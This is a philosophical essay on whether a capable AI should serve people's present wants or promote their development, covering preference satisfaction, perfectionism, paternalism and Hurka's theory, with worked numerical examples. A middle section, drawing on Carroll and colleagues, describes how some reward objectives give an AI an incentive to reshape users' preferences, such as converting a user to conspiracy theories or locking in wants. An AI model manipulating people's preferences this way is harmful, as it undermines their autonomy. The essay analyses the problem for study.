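# Should a powerful AI give people what they want or help them develop? Preference satisfaction, perfectionism and the positions between

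## The dilemma and the terms needed to state it

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial systems act in accordance with human aims and values. The technical problem is how to get a system to pursue an objective reliably, and the normative problem is what the objective should be. The normative problem involves an old philosophical dispute about what makes a person's life go well. Some philosophers hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Others, in a tradition that includes Aristotle, Aquinas and Marx, hold that certain activities and states make her life better whether or not she wants them. No government has been able to deliver either kind of good reliably to a whole population. A sufficiently capable AI might deliver either one, and its designers would then have to choose which it should pursue.

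If the AI serves the wants people have now, they may develop no further than those wants lead them. If it promotes growth that nobody asked for, it puts its judgement of the good life above the judgement of the people who have to live it.

Suppose an AI provides for a town of 1,000 adults and can reliably do whatever its designers built it to do. Nine hundred of them want only the pastimes they already have, such as cards, television and fishing. They are content, of sound mind, and harm nobody. The other 100 want to do something demanding, such as learning the cello or building a boat. The AI could serve requests, giving the 900 their pastimes and the 100 their lessons. It could steer everyone towards demanding pursuits. Or it could keep teachers, workshops and instruments available without pressing anyone to use them.

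### Three questions about the town

People may disagree about these policies because they disagree about what makes a life go well, what those with power may do to improve lives, or what is special about AI. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a life goes for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates the "for" with a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but not good for the painting. So the question in the town is whether the 900 are missing anything that would be good for them.

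As a theory of well-being, preference satisfaction implies that they are not, because a person's good consists in getting what she prefers and the 900 are getting it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which applies the standard theories of well-being to machines, supports this one with the philosopher Peter Railton's "resonance requirement", that whatever is good for someone must connect with what she values. Some defenders of the theory appeal to idealised preferences, meaning what a person would want if she were better informed and reasoned without error. If 50 of the 900 would ask for cello lessons if they knew what playing is like, the idealised version implies that those lessons are already good for them. "Preference satisfaction" also covers a claim about conduct, that an AI should act as if a person's good consisted in getting what she prefers. Someone could accept that claim and reject the theory,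 perhaps because she doubts that anyone else's guess about a person's good would be more accurate than the person's own preferences.

Perfectionism is the view that some activities and states make a human life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. On this view, the 900 may well be missing something. Steven Wall, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), distinguishes perfectionists who explain the good as the development of human nature, as Thomas Hurka does, from those who simply identify objective goods. Neither group has to believe in a single best life. People differ in talent and temperament, and goods such as friendship and understanding may be impossible to rank against each other, so a perfectionist need not want all 1,000 people in the town to be cellists. Wall also observes that an excellent life can require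 sacrificing one's own well-being. A perfectionist could therefore agree that the 900 are faring well and still think their lives lack something.

Even if she is right about that, it does not follow that anyone may act on it. Political perfectionism is the further view that those who hold power may use it to promote objectively good ways of living. It need not involve force (Wall's example is a subsidy for the arts), and Joseph Raz defends a liberal version that relies mainly on making good options available. Liberal neutrality is the opposing view, that those who hold power should not favour one reasonable conception of the good life over another. According to Wall, the most influential recent critics of perfectionist politics grant, at least for the sake of argument, that some ways of living are better than others, but argue that the state would still act illegitimately if it promoted the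 better ones. Perfectionism about value creates a presumption in favour of perfectionism in politics, but other considerations can defeat that presumption, so a person can consistently accept the first and reject the second.

Much of the resistance to political perfectionism comes from a worry about paternalism, which means acting on a person's behalf because one trusts one's own judgement of her good over hers. Laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets are a standard example. Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), distinguishes a weak paternalist, who would interfere only with bad means to a person's own ends, from a strong one, who would also interfere with the ends. Steering the whole town would be strong paternalism, since the 900 have made no mistake about how to get what they want. But political perfectionism need not be paternalistic. As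 Wall points out, a state might fund science because it values excellence, without aiming to improve any citizen's life.

Political philosophers developed most of these arguments with states in mind, and some depend on what states are like. A familiar objection to political perfectionism is that governments lack the competence to promote the good. That objection would be much weaker against an AI that understood people better than they understood themselves. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2025) argues that AI "choice engines" could help consumers overcome poor information and behavioural biases while preserving their autonomy.

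A more capable AI also has more power to shape what people want. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes an AI delegate that acts on a person's stated objective while gradually reducing her ability to revise it. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) warns that nudging, the practice of arranging choices so that people tend to pick the better option, could become "a kind of soft totalitarianism" at the scale AI allows. Such influence is a problem for every position. If the AI helped to produce the wants of the 900, its designers cannot simply cite those wants to justify what it does.

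The AI does not have to belong to a state either. More than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month, according to Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) in *Positive Alignment*, and private companies build many of those systems. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) applies the principle of neutrality to such developers but holds that they can only approximate it. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, argue more generally that any technology in wide use makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely, so none is neutral in its effects. This leaves open whether its designers can be neutral in their aims.

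### Gabriel's six targets

The word "alignment" hides the choice between wants and good, because it leaves open what the AI should align with. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six candidates, mostly for the simple case of one person and one AI:

1. Instructions: the AI does what she tells it to do.
2. Expressed intentions: it does what she means it to do.
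3. Revealed preferences: it does what her behaviour shows she prefers.
4. Informed preferences: it does what she would want if she were rational and informed.
5. Interests or well-being: it does what is objectively best for her.
6. Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this.

Having an AI follow people's intentions rather than their instructions deals with excessive literalism, the problem King Midas had when everything he touched turned to gold. Perfectionists and their opponents would both want the AI to understand what people mean, so this change doesn't divide them.

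Gabriel has three objections to revealed preferences. First, people prefer things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction for instance. Second, they have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. Third, they form adaptive preferences, which are preferences adjusted to restricted options. He cites Amartya Sen's observation that someone with few opportunities and little hope may reconcile herself to deprivation more easily than someone who grew up with more. Similarly, if the town has never had a music teacher, the fact that 900 people do not ask for one is weak evidence about what would be good for them.

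Informed preferences correct only some of this. Gabriel follows Hume in holding that a person can have full information, reason soundly about means, and still pursue any end. Someone who devotes her life to counting the blades of grass in a field, even though it harms her health and relationships, may have all her facts right. To call her project a mistake, one has to either appeal to her interests or claim that reason also governs the choice of ends, which Gabriel thinks is too contested to rely on.

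The dilemma arises between the fourth target, informed preferences, and the fifth, interests. The first four targets base the goal on a person's own wants, with corrections for error. An objective account of interests holds her to a standard even if she would never accept it. If all 900 try the cello for a month, learn everything relevant about it, and go back to their cards, the first four targets then all imply that the AI should leave them to it. The fifth might not, depending on what interests include. Gabriel mentions goods such as health, shelter, education, autonomy and social relationships, and he believes that disagreement about the core of well-being is fairly narrow. That seems plausible for shelter, but it is much less obvious that people would agree about the cello.

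Moving to values, as Gabriel recommends, postpones the problem. A set of principles can combine respect for people's direction with objective limits on what the AI may do, and he argues that the task is to find a fair way to choose such principles when people disagree. Whoever helps choose them will still have to decide whether the AI may steer the 900.

Present systems are towards the preference end of the list. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people compare a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people rate higher. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues named approaches that treat preferences as basic "preferentist", and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still describes such approaches as the dominant technical paradigm. IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at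 the Technical University of Munich, similarly finds that most widely used systems are built on the assumption that an AI which follows preferences will also follow values.

Laukkonen and colleagues reject that assumption because users may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding. They want AI to support human flourishing, but they recognise that a system with hidden views about the good life could become paternalistic. Their safeguard is consent. In "consented guidance" a user authorises the system to hold her to her own higher goals, whereas in "technocratic imposition" somebody else defines the goals for her. Consented guidance suits the 100 well, since a would-be cellist can ask the AI to keep her practising when she would rather stop. It is less clear what it offers the 900, who have not authorised such guidance and may have no higher goal for the AI to serve.

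### The dilemma as an argument

With these terms in hand, the dilemma can take the form of six premises and a conclusion.

Premise 1: An AI that provides for people takes its goals either from what they want or from a standard of what is good for them that applies regardless of what they want.

Premise 2: If it takes its goals from what they want, their development stops where their wants stop.

Premise 3: Many people's wants stop short of further development.

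Premise 4: Stagnation is a serious loss even if nobody minds it. Stagnation here means a lasting halt in the growth of people's abilities, knowledge and values while they get what they currently want.

Premise 5: If the AI takes its goals from a standard that holds whatever people want, it treats them paternalistically.

Premise 6: Paternalism towards competent adults is a serious wrong, even when the judgement behind it is correct.

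Conclusion: Whichever way the AI takes its goals, it brings about a serious loss or does a serious wrong.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. A defender of preference satisfaction can do this in two ways. She can deny premise 2 or premise 3 by arguing that wants grow, because people get bored or envy a neighbour who plays well, and start asking for more. That is a prediction that evidence could refute. Or she can deny premise 4 and hold that people lose nothing when they miss a development they did not want and would not have wanted on reflection. No evidence of stagnation would count against this second reply.

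Political perfectionists are more likely to attack premise 6. They can say that paternalism is sometimes not wrong, or that a large enough gain outweighs the wrong. LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026), a summary of work by the philosopher Jonathan Parry, presents an argument on the other side. Parry proposes that competent people have a right to control how others may use their good, much as they control the use of their bodies and property. If so, the steered card player has a complaint even if she ends up better off. A neutralist who agrees can accept the whole argument and deny only that its two horns are equally bad, since a powerful agent may not be entitled to prevent a loss that people bring on themselves.

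The positions in between challenge premises 1 and 5. One is Raz's liberal perfectionism. Another is capability provision, which aims to give people capabilities, meaning real opportunities to do or be something, whether or not they take them. A third group of proposals would have an AI widen human options. Some versions do this by raising people's empowerment, a measure from information theory of how much an agent's choices can affect its future situation. Defenders of these views can object that premise 1 omits a third source of goals, namely what people could do. They can also object to premise 5 on the grounds that offering someone a good option does not override her judgement.

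### Two tests

To escape the dilemma, a proposal must pass two tests, one for each horn. It passes the stagnation test if people would go on developing under it even if few or none of them asked to. It passes the paternalism test if the AI can carry it out without ranking ways of life for people and acting on that ranking against or around their own judgement. Compulsion works against a person's judgement, while withholding information from her or exploiting a weakness she does not notice works around it. An AI that ranked chess above cards but did not act on the ranking would pass. Someone who denies premise 4 can accept a proposal that fails the stagnation test, and someone who denies premise 6 can accept one that fails the paternalism test.

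Serving requests in the town appears to pass the paternalism test, at least if the AI has not shaped the requests, but it does badly on the stagnation test. The 100 are developing now, but if their number fell to ten and then to none, the lessons would end. Steering everyone does well on the stagnation test, because it keeps people developing for as long as the steering works, but it fails the paternalism test, because it overrides the judgement of 900 of them.

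The open workshops are harder to assess. The teachers stay even when nobody has asked for them, so a newcomer can always begin. Yet if the 900 never walk in, they stagnate even though the workshops are only a few streets away. The AI also chose to stock cellos instead of buying more card tables, and it is debatable whether that choice already ranks one way of life above another and acts on that ranking in a way that bypasses the card players' own judgement.

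## Preference satisfaction: letting people's wants set the goal

A designer who did not trust herself to choose between cellos and card tables could let the town decide. The AI would supply what people want, giving more weight to stronger preferences. Defenders of this rule have better reasons for it than reluctance to make the choice themselves.

One reason comes from Railton, whose resonance requirement ties a person's good to what that person values. If we told a card player that playing the cello is good for him, but admitted that he would never care about it however much he learned and however clearly he thought, he could fairly ask how it is good for him. The cello might make him a more accomplished human being, or the town a more cultured place, but neither is obviously a benefit to him.

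The economist John Harsanyi made a related point about who has the standing to judge. His principle of preference autonomy holds that a person's own wants are the final criterion of what is good or bad for her. He allowed for correcting preferences that rest on factual mistakes, and he excluded antisocial ones such as sadism and envy, but otherwise nobody was to rank another person's ends for her. He also proved a theorem about whole populations, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* restates for AI. Suppose that the AI and all the people have preferences consistent enough for utility functions to represent them, and that whenever everyone prefers one outcome to another, the AI does too. Then the AI's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

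$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

The sum has no extra term for excellence. If all 1,000 townspeople would rather have another card table than a cello, an AI that meets the theorem's conditions must also prefer the card table. A perfectionist will reject the unanimity condition, because she thinks everyone can prefer the worse thing. The theorem doesn't refute her, but it does show she must accept that the AI may prefer an outcome everyone would rather avoid.

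The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues for preference satisfaction without relying on a theory of well-being. He proposes that a machine should aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what they are, and treat human behaviour as evidence of them. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask before it acts and to accept correction, because an objection is information about its goal. An AI with a fixed list of excellences would lack that reason, and could dismiss the card players' objections as poor taste. Russell's argument is about how an AI should act, so even a perfectionist could accept it if she doubted that anyone could write the right list.

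### Which wants count

People's wants change over time, so the rule must specify whether it counts present preferences, which are what a person wants now, or lifetime preferences, which are what she wants at every stage of her life. We can count lifetime preferences by adding up how fully she gets what she wants at each stage, or by asking which whole life she would prefer. Derek Parfit illustrated the difference with an example of addiction. Somebody gets you hooked on a drug that brings no pleasure, and then supplies it free for life. You badly want the drug every morning and always get it, so the total rises, but most people would not choose such a life. However, a person forms a preference about her whole life at a particular time, and she may prefer a different life at 60 than she did at 20.

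The rule could also go by idealised preferences. In Railton's version, what counts is what a better-informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. It is hard to supply the information this requires. A card player can't learn what ten years of playing the cello are like by reading about it, and those years might leave him with quite different wants. Ten more years of cards would teach him something too. If the two informed versions of him disagree, someone has to decide which has authority, and his wants can't settle that because they are what is in dispute.

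### Helping people without imposing on them

Idealisation seems worth this trouble because help that ignores what someone would want on reflection can look like an imposition. Suppose Omar, an old man in the town, wants a library built there. The AI can give him a holiday he would love, or put the same money into a library that will open after his death. He knows all the facts and asks for the library. If the AI equates his well-being with his pleasure, it will send him on holiday for his own sake, and he will be furious.

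The same problem can arise without a public-spirited wish like his. Suppose a father and daughter share a music teacher. The AI can arrange four hours of lessons for each of them or seven for the daughter alone, and both want her to have the seven. An AI that counts up hours of benefit will choose the equal split because it provides eight hours in total, though nobody but the AI prefers that result. Someone who believes in objective facts about well-being can defend the choice by saying that the AI is following those facts, which leaves the familiar dispute about paternalism. But someone who thinks that value depends on people's attitudes would have to say that the AI has replaced the father and daughter's preference with its own or its designers'.

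Letting everyone's idealised preferences decide has strange results. If a woman wants the number of stones on a distant beach to be even, and it is odd, taking one stone away benefits her, although she will never know. A factory controller that reliably turns metal into paperclips might count as having preferences too. A further requirement, such as consciousness, could exclude it, but then the view no longer relies on preferences alone. People who will never exist would also have had preferences, both about worlds with them and about worlds without them. And if enough people far away want one stranger to suffer, their combined preferences could outweigh the stranger's.

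Most people will refuse to serve the sadists, as Harsanyi did. But a person who refuses has ranked some ends above others on grounds the sadists reject, so she can no longer object to perfectionism merely because it ranks ends. She can still object that it ranks far more of them, including ends that harm nobody. This substantial difference suggests a tolerable compromise, in which a helper refuses some requests but otherwise stays close to the recipient's own priorities, so Omar would get his library.

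### How serving present wants can halt development

None of this shows that following wants leads to stagnation. For that, consider Nora, one of the 900. She spends her evenings in comfort, with cards and television, and has sometimes thought about studying geology. Her ratings out of ten depend on what she has been doing:

| When the AI asks her | Comfort | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 8 | 5 |
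| After five years of comfort | 8 | 3 |
| After five years of study | 4 | 9 |

There is also a treatment that would make her rate lying still at 10. Today she would rate it at 1.

If the AI serves Nora's present wants, it gives her comfort, which she rates 8, rather than study, which she rates 5. Five years later it asks again, so as not to rely on old data. She now rates comfort 8 and study 3, so comfort's lead has grown from three points to five. However often the AI asks, she still prefers comfort. She never reaches the condition in which she would have rated study 9, even though the AI has never refused her anything or lied to her.

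Suppose instead that the AI scores each course by how satisfied she would be with it after five years. She would rate study 9 and comfort 8, so the AI should get her to study, although she prefers cards. The rule favours development here only because she would rate study higher. If she came to like comfort more over the five years and rated it 9.5, the same rule would favour comfort.

If we add up her satisfaction over her lifetime, the answer depends on how long she has left. Suppose her yearly rating of study climbs steadily from 5 to 9 over the first five years, for a total of 35 points, while comfort brings 8 a year, for a total of 40. After that, study gains a point a year on comfort, so the totals are equal after ten years. On this measure, she should stay comfortable if she has eight years to live, but study if she has 30, because study would then total 260 points and comfort 240.

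The AI could also aim for the highest satisfaction attainable by any route. Then it should give her the treatment, which scores 10 against 9 for study and, if it works at once, brings 300 points over 30 years. The treatment also comes out best under the rules that count later or lifetime satisfaction, which favoured study only because the treatment was not an option.

If the AI needs Nora's consent to change her wants, and she decides by today's ratings, she will refuse both the study and the treatment because she rates each below comfort. A rule that lets the AI teach her but not drug her must specify which changes in a person's wants are legitimate, and her ratings can't settle that. Going by her present wants respects her judgement but keeps those wants fixed. Counting the wants that the AI could induce in her rewards it for manipulating her.

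### When the AI can change the wants it serves

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this kind of problem. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent moves from state to state by its actions, and one fixed reward function scores each step. Their version adds a variable, $\theta$, for the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change $\theta$, and each value of $\theta$ has its own reward function. To tell the AI to maximise reward, a designer now has to choose which $\theta$ does the scoring. Two of the possible objectives are

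$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \qquad U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ the AI's action at step $t$. Initial scoring judges the whole future by the wants the person starts with. Real-time scoring judges each step by the wants she has at that step.

Their main example is Bob, who does not want the AI to show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he will become someone who always wants them. Under real-time scoring, the AI loses 100 points the first time it shows him one and gains 100 each time after that, so it will always convert him if it plans three or more steps ahead. Initial scoring prevents this, but if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it leads the AI to keep him one and to turn him back if he ever changes. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in" and note that periodic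 retraining may not fix it, because a locked-in person can express the same preference again, as Nora's answers after five years of comfort illustrate.

Under initial scoring, the AI may still change people's wants. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that scores by his initial wants will urge him into poetry and keep him there, even though this loses 10 points per step by the ratings he then has.

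Limiting how far ahead the AI plans helps in some cases and makes others worse. A recommender that looks only one step ahead has no reason to reshape someone's tastes for a later gain, but it will serve clickbait because it ignores the trust it is losing. Planning further ahead can give an AI a reason to change someone's wants, as Nora's ten-year break-even point illustrates. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases with two possible sets of wants, an AI maximising real-time reward will bring about the change once it plans far enough ahead, if the new wants allow a higher average score in the long run.

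They compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages influence people would object to or makes the AI too cautious to be of much use. The most cautious one lets the AI act only if every reward function the person could come to have rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. If the AI does nothing, Nora goes on playing cards. Her present self rates studying lower than that, so the AI may not promote it, even though her studious self would be grateful.

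These toy examples show that each objective can fail, not how often it would. They also assume that the AI knows exactly how its actions will change people, which makes the result more worrying, because the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. Carroll and colleagues add that a different story about Bob, with the same mathematics, can make the influence look desirable. So no formula over ratings can be expected to distinguish teaching from manipulation. They conclude that there may be no definitive optimum, but that people often manage to help one another acceptably without one, and designers might aim for the same.

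Their model has no explicit place for preferences about one's own preferences, but a defender of present wants can appeal to them. If Nora rates comfort 8 today but wishes she preferred studying, an AI that served all her present wants would help her change. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) defends a similar design for AI advisers, which emphasises a person's aspirations and her identity over time. Lang was replying to the philosopher Matthieu Queloz, who had objected that those with more power could use such advisers to manipulate their users. Lang says the design should rule out interference by third parties if developers honour it, but that is a large condition. Like consented guidance, such advisers can help only people who already have higher goals, so they weaken premise 2 of the dilemma only for those people.

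### Wants that stop where concepts stop

Nora at least knows that geology exists, but people cannot aspire to something they have no idea of, and a very capable AI could probably do many things for them that they have never imagined. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* uses an analogy, because nobody can give examples of options that humans cannot conceive. He supposes that ants had somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests, meaning that the humans do what the ants want "by the ants' own concepts". Seven short memoirs by such humans describe ways this might go.

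In the opening memoir, humans who serve an ant colony take great satisfaction in building its bridges and spearing anteaters. When ants begin to die in large numbers from a disease, the humans have no theory of infection and don't look for one, because nothing the ants wanted required it. They carry on with their tasks while colonies collapse. The humans stagnate along with the ants, and the ants lose colonies they plainly care about.

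Giving the humans more freedom causes other problems. If they may pursue the satisfaction of killing anteaters by any means, they farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies. If they may study but otherwise do only the usual tasks, they identify a deadly fungus and watch it spread. If they may only pass on information, they cannot explain infection to an ant. If they may act on their science, but only in ways that ants can recognise, they can lead infected ants away from the colony but not use an antifungal. In another memoir, the ant hill is sacred. The humans fill planets with laboratories to protect it, and the ants stay on Earth in unaltered hills, although they might have liked to spread.

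In the last memoir, which is about idealised preferences, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides, amid controversy, that they would probably like some ants to travel at close to the speed of light, so as to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question has a meaningful answer, because a creature that understood the options would no longer be much like an ant. If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for them. This is a more extreme form of the problem with the card player's two informed selves.

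The analogy is weaker for people than for ants because people have repeatedly acquired concepts their ancestors lacked, and then wanted things because of them, whereas no ant will ever understand infection. Conitzer considers whether people, with enough effort and help, could come to understand whatever matters to a superintelligent AI. He finds no grounds for confidence that they could, and notes that after a century physicists still struggle to picture quantum mechanics intuitively. If he is too pessimistic, people's wants could still expand only as long as they kept learning, and an AI that serves their present wants does nothing to keep them learning. So the argument applies to the town even if its inhabitants could eventually understand anything in the universe.

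### The case against preferences as a target

The objections so far concern which of Nora's preferences an AI should serve. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* questions whether preferences are basic enough to serve at all. A bare preference is only a ranking of one option above another. Without knowing the reasons behind Nora's rankings, an AI cannot tell how she would choose among options she has never encountered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people first evaluate options under particular concepts, such as beauty or helpfulness, then weigh those evaluations against each other where they can, and then decide. Sometimes they can't weigh them. For example, a person choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom may find neither option better, nor the two equally good. On this account, the table of Nora's ratings was already a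 distortion, because it put comfort and study on one scale, which she may not be able to do.

Two decision-making experiments by Cettolin and Riedl give this some support. About half of the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow (cited in Li 2026, *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*).

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept scalar rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. They object to using such rewards for an assistant that serves someone throughout her life. Informed preferences can account for changes that come from learning facts, but a person may also change through drift, an act of will, or adaptation to oppressive surroundings, and then her later preferences are no better informed than her earlier ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with the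 norms of a social role, which for a general-purpose AI means the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits its uncertainty about what a person values, helps her make hard choices without claiming to know the best answer, lets her values grow without manipulating or restricting them, and respects other people.

A preferentist can reply that much of the critique concerns crude ways of representing preferences. She can allow preferences that have gaps, concern whole lives, or come with reasons. If an AI looks to the values that explain Nora's choices, those values are still Nora's, so Railton's requirement is satisfied. Li describes a proposal of this sort by Edelman and colleagues (2025), who distinguish "thin" values, which come with little or no justification, from "thick" ones, which carry enough content to show why they deserve to guide conduct. They warn that aligning AI with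 thin values risks turning the products of addiction, manipulation and unequal power into norms. A preferentist could welcome the extra information, but she would want to know who judges whether a justification is good enough.

She can also ask where the norms of a good assistant come from. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate and agree on them, so people's preferences would still shape the norms indirectly. A role may also reproduce the dilemma instead of resolving it. In Li's example, AI in hospitals would have to follow the shared principles of medical ethics, including autonomy (respect for the patient's own decisions) and beneficence (concern for the patient's good). These two principles conflict in the hard cases.

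Another, more technical reply comes from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who suggest giving an assistant complete preferences within each context and none between contexts, to stop it from steering people towards requests that are easy to satisfy. The AI would try to help Nora play cards well when she is playing and study well when she is studying, and would have no reason to move her from one to the other. But an AI that can commit itself in advance might still have one. Suppose that of 100 card evenings, 80 start well and 20 start badly, and that Nora switches to study on half of each kind. If the AI got her to switch on all 20 bad evenings and 30 of the good ones, she would still switch half the time, but whenever she kept playing, the cards would go well. An AI that judged the plan as a whole would prefer this, and would have to manage her evenings to get it. Preference gaps between contexts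 therefore reduce the incentive to manipulate but may not remove it.

The good assistant handles stagnation better than an AI that only serves requests, because it would not discourage Nora's interest in geology to keep her easy to please. But although it lets people's values grow, it isn't obliged to prompt that growth, so if Nora's interest never revives, she won't go back to studying geology.

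A preferentist can concede all this and still reject premise 4 by denying that Nora has lost anything. At 70, Nora has had the life she wanted and regrets nothing. She could have become someone who loved geology, but that person never existed, so nobody misses it. Conitzer comes close to this view when he says of the opportunities the ants forgo that "maybe we can settle for that", so long as people admit the limitation. But settling implies that something has been lost, which the preferentist denies.

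The preferentist's answer is most persuasive if Nora chose cards knowing how much she would come to enjoy study. If that knowledge would have changed her choice, she did lose something by the standard of her own idealised preferences. The answer also does not cover every halt that people fail to notice. The ants in the opening memoir never minded lacking a theory of infection, because they could not conceive of one, but they presumably minded dying. A halt is harmless on the preferentist's own terms only if people are content with its consequences as well as with the halt itself.

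## Hurka's perfectionism: the good as developed human nature

In *Perfectionism* (1993), the Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that a human life is good to the degree that it develops human nature. He would say that Nora's life lacked something even if she regrets nothing, because she could have understood a great deal about how the earth works and did not.

Hurka does not say that this is bad *for* Nora. Von Kriegstein notes in *Perfection and Success* that Hurka has repeatedly argued against the notions of well-being and "good for", preferring to speak simply of what is good. Railton's resonance requirement is about what is good for a person, so it does not apply directly to Hurka's theory. But the card player can still ask why anyone should promote an excellence that he would never care about. Other perfectionists, such as the philosopher Gwen Bradford, offer perfectionism as an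 account of well-being, so they also have to answer Railton.

### Which properties count

Hurka's argument would be circular if he identified human nature by first deciding which human properties are worth developing. One traditional view, that human nature consists of whatever distinguishes humans from other animals, has two problems. First, humans are also the only animals that light fires and kill for sport, and doing more of either doesn't seem to make a life better. Second, the view makes the human good depend on what else exists. If machines came to reason as well as people do, reasoning would no longer be distinctively human, but it would be strange if a person's reasoning then became less valuable.

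Hurka therefore looks for essential properties, those that nothing could lack and still be human. Some of these are trivial, such as occupying space, which a stone also does. He excludes them by counting only the essential properties that humans have as living things. Gilabert's *Perfectionism and Dignity* summarizes what remains as certain physical capacities, theoretical rationality and practical rationality.

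Physical perfection is the good functioning of the body, which athletes develop furthest. Theoretical rationality is the capacity to form beliefs on evidence, and developing it leads to knowledge. Practical rationality is the capacity to form aims and carry them out, and developing it leads to achievement. Hurka rejects the traditional view that a person's own perfection must include acting morally, so a gifted embezzler could be highly developed. A perfectionist would have to condemn his fraud for the harm it does to other people's development.

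In his encyclopedia entry *Perfectionism*, which shares its title with his book, Hurka (2021) calls theories that simply list objective goods perfectionist only in a broad sense. A list is easier to defend item by item, since nobody has to derive the value of friendship from what is essential to living humans. But anyone who defends a list must still explain why it includes friendship and not stamp collecting. In Hurka's narrower theory, the explanation is that every good on the list develops a capacity that makes us human.

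### How to measure a developed life

Hurka measures knowledge by how well a person's beliefs fit together, not by how important the subject is. He gives a simple model in *Games and the Good*, his two-part paper with Tasioulas. Each thing a person knows is worth one unit, plus one more for every other thing she knows that it helps explain.

Suppose Nora had studied geology after all. She knows how the earth's plates move, which explains to her how mountains form and why volcanoes erupt, and each of those explains two facts about the local rocks. The four facts are worth one unit each, the two middle principles three each, and the theory of plates seven:

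$$4 \times 1 + 2 \times 3 + 1 \times 7 = 17$$

If she had instead learned seven unconnected facts, such as the number of grains of sand on each of seven beaches, she would have only seven units. Hurka calls the model artificial and suggests ways to enrich it, such as giving extra value to precise knowledge or to explanations that unify very different facts.

He measures achievement in the same way, except that the lower items are means to the higher ones. A woman who builds a boat has to make a hull and a rig. If each of those takes two further pieces of work, the finished boat is worth 17 units by the same calculation, whereas seven unrelated errands would be worth seven.

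Because this measure does not depend on subject matter, it does not automatically rank the cello above cards. Hurka mentions bridge alongside chess as a game whose best players we admire, so an expert bridge player among the 900 may well have achieved more than a beginner who can barely play a scale on the cello. An AI that applied the theory would have to look at how people play, and it would probably give most of their television watching a low score.

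The model has no formula for weighing knowledge, achievement and bodily fitness against one another. In later work, Hurka favours a well-rounded life, in which a good matters more the less of it a person already has. A scholar who has never made anything would then gain more from building the boat than from learning another theorem.

### Adding up everyone's perfection

Hurka's theory also covers how people should act. *Consequentialist Perfectionism* (Haji, 2010) gives his basic principle as promoting the greatest development of the nature of all humans at all times. A person must therefore give a stranger's development the same weight as her own. People not yet born count too, so an AI following the principle could not let the town's musical tradition die just because nobody alive wanted lessons.

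"Greatest" means there is no level at which people have developed enough. Steven Wall, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks this demand suits Hurka's kind of perfectionism better than the kind that lists goods. If someone with extraordinary talent stops at a modest level, it is hard to say she has perfected her nature. But her life might still contain enough friendship, knowledge and beauty to be a success. An AI working from a list could therefore decide that the 900 were doing well enough and stop, while an AI following Hurka would always have a reason to help them develop further if it could.

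The principle also requires some way of comparing gains to different people. Suppose the AI has only enough teachers for one of two programmes. It can raise the 900 from 10 units of perfection each to 13, or raise the 100 from 30 to 50. The choice depends on how it adds up the gains:

| How the AI counts a person's units | Gain from teaching the 900 | Gain from teaching the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| As they stand | 2,700 | 2,000 |
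| Squared, so that greater perfections get extra weight | 62,100 | 160,000 |
| By their square roots, so that early gains get extra weight | about 399 | about 159 |

No perfectionist has proposed squaring or taking square roots as the true formula, but these examples illustrate how the AI's choice depends on the weighting. The AI should teach the many if each unit counts equally, but the few if greater perfections get enough extra weight, even though the few were already far ahead.

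In his book, Hurka also rejects simple addition, but for a different reason. On simple addition, a world of 50,000 people with one unit each (50,000 in total) is better than a world of 1,000 people with 40 each (40,000). Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion, and Hurka finds it even more repellent when the units measure excellence rather than something like pleasure. Averaging avoids it, but implies that adding a person of slightly below average development makes the world worse. Hurka defends a view in between, on which each additional person adds value, but less as the population grows. This view does not help the AI choose between its two programmes, because the town has 1,000 people either way. The average gain is 2.7 units for the first programme and 2.0 for the second, so averaging favours the many, as addition does.

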